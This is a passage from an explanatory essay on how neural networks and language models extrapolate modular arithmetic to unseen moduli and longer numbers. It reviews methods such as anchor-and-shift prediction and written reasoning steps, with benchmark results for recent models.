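Instead of building in a particular rule, Ousherovitch and Wang train a network to predict how a function changes when its parameter changes. They call the method the Relational Task Extrapolator. In their cannon example, the method reaches the target speed of 65 by taking the trajectory for speed 60, the top of the training range, as an anchor and applying a shift of +5. Both are familiar from training, where a shift of +5 also separates speeds 40 and 45, for example. Only the combination is new. The prediction has the form

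f_target(x) ≈ Ψ(x, f_anchor, φ)

where φ is the shift and Ψ is a network trained on pairs of known functions. In the main experiments, the method has to work out the anchor and shift from a few examples of the new function. It fits a small network to these examples and uses the result to place the new function on a map of the training functions. The nearest training function becomes the anchor, and the difference in position becomes the shift.

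Ousherovitch and Wang tested this on five families of functions. They compared it with several alternatives, including an ordinary network that received the true parameter of the new function. The table gives mean squared errors just outside the training range:

| Family | Parameter outside the range | Ordinary network, given the parameter | Anchor and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Coefficient of x² | 118,000 | 733 |
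| Cubic | Cubic coefficient | 3.24 | 1.53 |
| Exponential | Growth rate | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Sine wave plus a trend | Slope of the trend | 0.25 | 0.051 |
| Triangle wave plus a trend | Slope of the trend | 0.48 | 0.048 |

The ordinary network failed even though it was given the parameter. This suggests that giving a network the modulus might not be enough either, unless the network also divides by it.

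The new method's advantage ranged from a factor of about 160 for quadratics to only 1.4 for exponentials, and its errors grew with distance from the training range. For triangle waves, its error was 0.048 just outside that range, 2.05 for slopes three successive shifts away, and 7.33 for slopes four shifts away. An ordinary network's errors were 9.69 at three shifts and 29.2 at four.

The method assumes that the necessary shift occurred somewhere in training. If a task needs "a completely alien mechanism", Ousherovitch and Wang write, "it remains unreachable". Their error bound also assumes that a small change in the parameter causes only a small change in the output. Remainders break this assumption where they jump. As we saw, changing the modulus from 30 to 30.1 moves the answer at x = 90 from 0 to 29.8.

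Only the slope of the trend changes in these tests. The sine and triangle waves always repeat every 20/7 units, so the tests include no new periods, let alone new moduli. The anchor therefore already contains the right wave, and the network only has to add a straight line.

Ousherovitch and Wang's nearest test to modular arithmetic used parity, a sum modulo 2, so the modulus never varied. They fine-tuned a language model to say whether a hidden set of two to five bits contained an odd number of ones, then tested it on sets of six. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The new method, which treats a set of six as a known set plus one more bit, gave 66.1%. When they told the model which five bits and which extra bit to use, it scored 100%. The model had evidently learned how to extend a known set but often failed to find the right set to extend.

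For new moduli, success would depend on how the designer describes a shift. Going from modulus 10 to 20 and going from 20 to 30 are both shifts of +10, but one doubles the width of the teeth while the other widens them by only half. Ratios are more suitable, because

x mod 30 = 1.5 × ((x/1.5) mod 20)

For x = 77, dividing by 1.5 gives 51.33, which leaves a remainder of 11.33 when divided by 20, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives 17. The ratio 1.5 also occurs among the training moduli, for example between 10 and 15. Expressed as a ratio, modulus 30 is therefore a new combination of an anchor and a stretch from training. But the designer has to know that stretching is the right relation, and the anchor function must accept inputs that aren't whole numbers.

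### Is it still learning if the designer supplies the rule?

One objection is that these networks extrapolate only because their designers already knew the answer. Fujisawa and Kanai warn that building in a strong bias for one task amounts to solving part of it by hand. This applies most clearly to x/m, where a person supplies the division and the final multiplication. The network only has to remove the whole-number part, which a programmer could do in one line of code.

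The objection is weaker against the version of BRo-JEPA that learned its own angles. Jha and colleagues initialized these angles randomly and never gave the predictor the modulus. Training moved them to multiples of 36 degrees because the data include the step from 9 back to 0. Ten steps of +1 must return every digit to its starting point, so ten times each angle must be a whole number of turns. The designers built in the idea that shifts are rotations and that a shift of k rotates k times as far, but the model learned the number 10 from the data. The encoder also had to learn to arrange images of handwritten digits so that the rotations worked. This version did as well as the one with fixed angles, so the designers needed to know that the task was cyclic, but not the length of the cycle.

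This division of labour is common in machine learning. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image, which may be why they did best on unfamiliar alphabets in the Omniglot experiment, and few people would say that they don't learn. Without such an assumption, a network may not find the regularity at all. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin (2024) examines whether standard networks can classify rotated digits when some of the rotations are missing from training. The theory covers infinitely wide networks but also reproduces the failures of ordinary ones. Perin concludes that conventional deep networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that the designer hasn't built in.

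Building in the right structure doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to use it correctly. When all 32 points in BRo-JEPA shared one learned angle, the result depended on the angle's starting value. In one experiment, the angle settled at 36 degrees and the model worked. With a different range of starting values, it settled at 288 degrees, and accuracy fell sharply on both training and new shifts. Five steps of 288 degrees make exactly four full turns, so digits five apart, such as 0 and 5, end up in the same place. Separate angles avoid this because they can settle on different multiples of 36 degrees. In one run, the 32 angles settled on thirteen different values.

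Researchers have had the same difficulty with networks designed for ordinary arithmetic. Trask and colleagues introduced the neural arithmetic logic unit after their tests of the identity function. It pushes its weights towards −1, 0 and 1. With exactly these weights, it can subtract, ignore or add an input of any size, so it extrapolates perfectly if training finds the right ones. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2022) report in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* that training often doesn't find them. They describe several later designs meant to fix this, including one that restarts training from new random weights whenever its error stops improving.

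## Do language models that write out their steps extrapolate further?

Language models that write out their steps can handle longer numbers than models that answer at once, and small transformers trained to write steps can solve many tasks absent from their training. Writing out the steps helps because it breaks a large, new problem into many small ones like those in their training. The models still have difficulty carrying out a long series of steps without a mistake.

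### Long division, digit by digit

To find 7,654 mod 37 by long division, we go through the digits from the left and keep a running remainder r, which starts at 0. For each digit d, we replace r with

(10r + d) mod 37

| Digit | 10r + d | Multiple of 37 to subtract | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 76 | 74 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 254 | 222 | 32 |

The answer is 32. The running remainder never exceeds 36, so there are 37 × 10 = 370 combinations of a remainder and a digit. A hundred-digit number needs a hundred rounds, but each round uses one of these same combinations, so a model that has learned all 370 needs no new arithmetic for longer numbers.

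A new modulus changes these combinations. With modulus 41, the running remainders for 7,654 are 7, 35, 27 and 28. But we can break each round into smaller operations. To reduce 254 modulo 37, we subtract 37 six times, until the result is below 37. No round needs more than nine subtractions, each made up of one-digit subtractions with borrowing. These operations are the same for every modulus, and a larger modulus only adds digits. The modulus is now a written number that the model copies, compares and subtracts, whereas the networks that add on a circle store it in their weights.

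Writing out steps also lets a transformer do more operations in sequence. Each new token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential operations the model can do in that pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input to another full pass. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth".

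The cost is that errors can accumulate. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then N steps are all right with probability

pᴺ

If errors are independent, the chance that a calculation contains none is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps. A thousand-step calculation would therefore be error-free 37% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per step, and 99% of the time at 99.999%. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this formula on five older language models in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*. In one task, the models had to track seven variables through a series of shifts and modular additions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, did best, with an estimated accuracy of 98.7% per step. At that rate, the formula predicts 52% accuracy after 50 steps, and the measured figure was 55%.

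### Longer numbers without written steps

Models that answer directly often fail on longer numbers because they never learned to use the extra digits. Ignoring those digits doesn't change the answer for modulus 100, but it can for modulus 101. For example, 4,321 and 54,321 both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 100, but they leave 79 and 84 when divided by 101.

Xu and colleagues, whose 2024 analysis explained this contrast, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo a fixed modulus. In the training sums, the longer number had four digits. The table gives their accuracy by the length of the longer number:

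| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% |

According to their theory, these models keep only the last four digits of each number, which explains even the strange scores. Since 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, dropping the fifth digits changes the answer by the sum of those digits. That sum lies between 1 and 18, so it is never a multiple of 101 and the model is always wrong. With six digits or more, the numbers formed by the dropped digits add up to a multiple of 101 about once in 101 times, and the model is right in those cases. When the modulus is 150, 10,000 leaves a remainder of 100, so dropping the digits doesn't change the answer whenever that total is a multiple of 3.

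In an even simpler setting, *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) found several causes of failure, each masked by the one before. Shintani trained tiny transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written like 49+07=056. These sums contain every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so no column in three-digit addition needs a new rule.

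The models still failed at three-digit addition, and the first obstacle was the layout. The basic model got 92% of two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% when the same sums had extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056. Training on both layouts raised this to 44%. The second obstacle was the hundreds column. In two-digit sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is only ever a carry, 0 or 1, and the models kept treating it as a carry in three-digit sums. After training on examples aimed at this mistake, they got the top two digits right in 31% to 69% of three-digit sums, depending on the carries, but the whole answer right in at most 4.5%.

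The models could not yet combine the right lower digits with the right upper ones. Examples that taught this raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control group given the same amount of other data. When a slightly larger model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, at least 95% of the errors were in the tens digit alone. A final set of examples aimed at that digit raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

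Shintani made each repair by adding training examples, so the models didn't learn to extrapolate by themselves. But the experiment shows that a model can know every small operation and still apply some of them to the wrong digits, even when it writes out the procedure.

Pretrained language models show similar weaknesses when they have no room to write. In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave small models multiplication problems and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 67% right when both numbers had one or two digits, but 27% when both had three. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correct modulo 2 (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern.

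The closest evidence on unfamiliar moduli comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", with k from 2 to 100. Accuracy was low for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. The model did better on questions about cyclic concepts such as months, which require the same kind of addition, so the form of the question probably caused some of the errors.

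A model can also represent the numbers well without using them properly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a one-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A simple formula could read the last digit of each number being added from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent.

### Written steps and unseen parity tasks

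*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that written steps help with new tasks. In its experiments, each task has a hidden set of positions in a string of bits, and the answer is the sum of the bits at those positions, modulo 2. A transformer receives examples from one task and must infer the hidden positions from these examples to answer for a new string.

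One version of the model was trained to give only the final answer, and another to write the running total after each hidden position. For example, if the hidden positions are 1, 2 and 4 and the string is 11010, all three bits are 1, so the running totals modulo 2 are 1, 0 and 1. With ten-bit strings and two hidden positions, there are 45 tasks, one for each pair of positions. Without written steps, the model did only slightly better than chance on unseen tasks, no matter how many other tasks it had trained on. With written steps, it became almost perfect on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks grew.

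Abedsoltan and colleagues then used fifteen-bit strings and up to seven hidden positions. The model needed to train on only about 122 tasks to exceed 95% accuracy on unseen ones. There are 6,435 possible sets of seven positions, so training left out over 6,300 tasks.

Their theory explains why so few tasks can be enough. If a task consists of T steps with D options for each, there are Dᵀ tasks, but a learner only has to see every option at every step. For a suitable learner, they prove that

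D ln(100DT)

randomly chosen training tasks suffice, given enough examples of each. With D = 15 and T = 7, this comes to about 139. Without written steps, every set of positions is a separate option, and the learner would have to see nearly all of them.

The same theory predicts when the method should fail, and Abedsoltan and colleagues tested that prediction with ten-bit strings and three hidden positions. When they removed every training task that contained both position 4 and position 6, the model still scored 96.2% on those tasks. When they removed every task whose second hidden position was 5, it scored 45.6%, about the same as guessing. The model could combine familiar steps in new ways but couldn't carry out a step missing from training. Ousherovitch and Wang likewise read the result as interpolation within a shared structure.

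For remainders, the size of the written steps therefore matters. A model that does each round of long division as a single step needs steps for modulus 41 that it never learned from modulus 37, much like the missing position 5. If it writes out the comparisons and subtractions instead, it only has to combine familiar steps in a new way.

Besides changing how the model computes, the parity experiment also gave it more information. The examples in the prompt included the running totals, which make it much easier to work out each hidden position than the final answer alone does. The researchers also supplied the procedure in the training data, so the model didn't have to discover it.

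### Longer calculations in recent language models

Even strong models make mistakes when adding long numbers if they are told to give only the answer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write "just the answer". In their February 2026 results, the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, fell well below 100% on longer numbers.

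Many of the errors came from carrying a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10. For several models, the errors looked roughly independent, as in the formula pᴺ. GPT-5 more often misaligned the digits. It did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits each.

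Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, compared the same model with little and with much written reasoning. The tests covered 44 combinations of task and number format, including arithmetic, comparisons and conversions. The scores, from August 2026, are the share of answers that were exactly right:

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
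| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 did almost as well on longer numbers as on shorter ones. Extended reasoning used about 21 times as many tokens and slightly lowered performance on the shorter numbers, perhaps because it only added chances to make mistakes there. The improvement on longer numbers was about three times as large for calculations and digit operations as for tasks such as comparing or converting numbers. We would expect this if writing out steps helps mainly with carrying out a procedure. Ni calls the longer numbers "out-of-domain", but the benchmark sets that boundary, which may not match the range of numbers in Gemini's training data.

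Writing out their reasoning also lets models carry out longer calculations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps a model could complete in a single turn. Each step involved retrieving a value and combining it with the result so far. Without written reasoning, models completed only a few steps. With it, in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If a round of long division were about as hard as one of these steps, GPT-5 could have found the remainder of a number with about 2,000 digits.

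This is evidence against a much lower limit that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) proposed in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, on puzzles about rearranging items, and found that accuracy without tools fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 moves. They attribute the drop to how transformers use attention. But their puzzles also required the models to find the right moves, which is harder than following a known procedure.

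### What did the small networks lack?

Bolton and colleagues note that by October 2026, language models had resolved several open Erdős problems and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. The failure of small networks on moduli 21 to 40 clearly does not set a limit on what AI can do. Among other differences, current systems are larger than those networks and more broadly trained. They also use written steps, tools, checking and stated rules, some of which researchers have tested much more thoroughly than others.

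The evidence is strongest for written steps, because both the parity experiment and Ni's comparison changed how much a model wrote while keeping the type of model the same. But accuracy did not improve when Chapra and colleagues forced models to write out their intermediate states in more detail.

Researchers have tested tools too. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy on long sums didn't drop substantially. It still failed when it didn't run any code or copied the result wrongly. On the puzzles of Guo, Wu and Yiu, models with tools scored 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone. For newer models, the benefit depends on the task:

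- In August 2026, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reported 97.6% accuracy for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, and only modest gains from writing code.
- In September 2026, code and web access together raised the overall scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on the mathematical constructions in *The Endless Exam* (2026).
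- In June 2026, *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reported that models generally did worse with code, because they resorted to brute-force calculations that ran out of time.

Success with a tool is also weak evidence that the network itself extrapolates. Python can compute remainders for any modulus, so the model only has to recognise the problem and write an expression such as 7654 % 37.

In the best test of checking, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*) trained three-layer transformers to simplify expressions modulo 11, one operation at a time. For example, (7 + 5) × 3 becomes 1 × 3 and then 3. Each expression had 20 operations, and the models differed in how many steps they learned to write. Those that wrote only a few did badly on their own. Accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 written steps, perhaps because a model that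 stops after 18 still has two operations to do at once.

Gai and colleagues also ran the same models with an external checker. At each step, the model generated 16 candidates, and the checker accepted only a correct one. With the checker, accuracy stayed high no matter how few steps the model had learned to write. Models that wrote 19 or 20 steps were just as accurate without it.

This checker always had access to the correct next step, which makes it far more powerful than a model that reviews its own work. A model that was right only half the time would fail all 16 attempts about once in 65,000 steps, if the attempts were independent. Long division can be checked without knowing the answer in advance. For example, if 7,654 ÷ 37 gives 206 remainder 32, we can confirm that 37 × 206 + 32 = 7,654 and that 32 is smaller than 37. But the experiment didn't test such checks. It also used only the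 modulus 11, so it doesn't show that checking helps with a new modulus.

Stated rules are the least tested of the four, although they may matter most for the 20-20 result. Bencomo and colleagues' networks had to infer the modulus from examples, while a language model is usually given both the modulus and the word "mod", whose meaning it has learned from text. Some evidence suggests that being told what to do makes a large difference. Ousherovitch and Wang's language model reached 100% on sets of six bits once they told it which bits to use. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, given a sketch of the solution to each of 57 mathematical problems, completed 162 of 171 attempts within its first block of reasoning. Some models still need a lot of writing to carry out a method they are given. Opus completed 113 attempts in its first block, and 153 when it could continue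 for eight blocks.

None of these studies tests the effect of being told the rule for remainders separately from the effect of writing out the steps. An experimenter could give a current model twenty numbers paired with their remainders for a modulus such as 5,323, without saying that they are remainders, and ask for the next answer. Other versions of the prompt could name the rule but not the modulus, or state both. Running each version with code switched off, both with and without written reasoning, would show how much of the model's advantage over the small networks comes from being told the rule and how much from writing out the steps.
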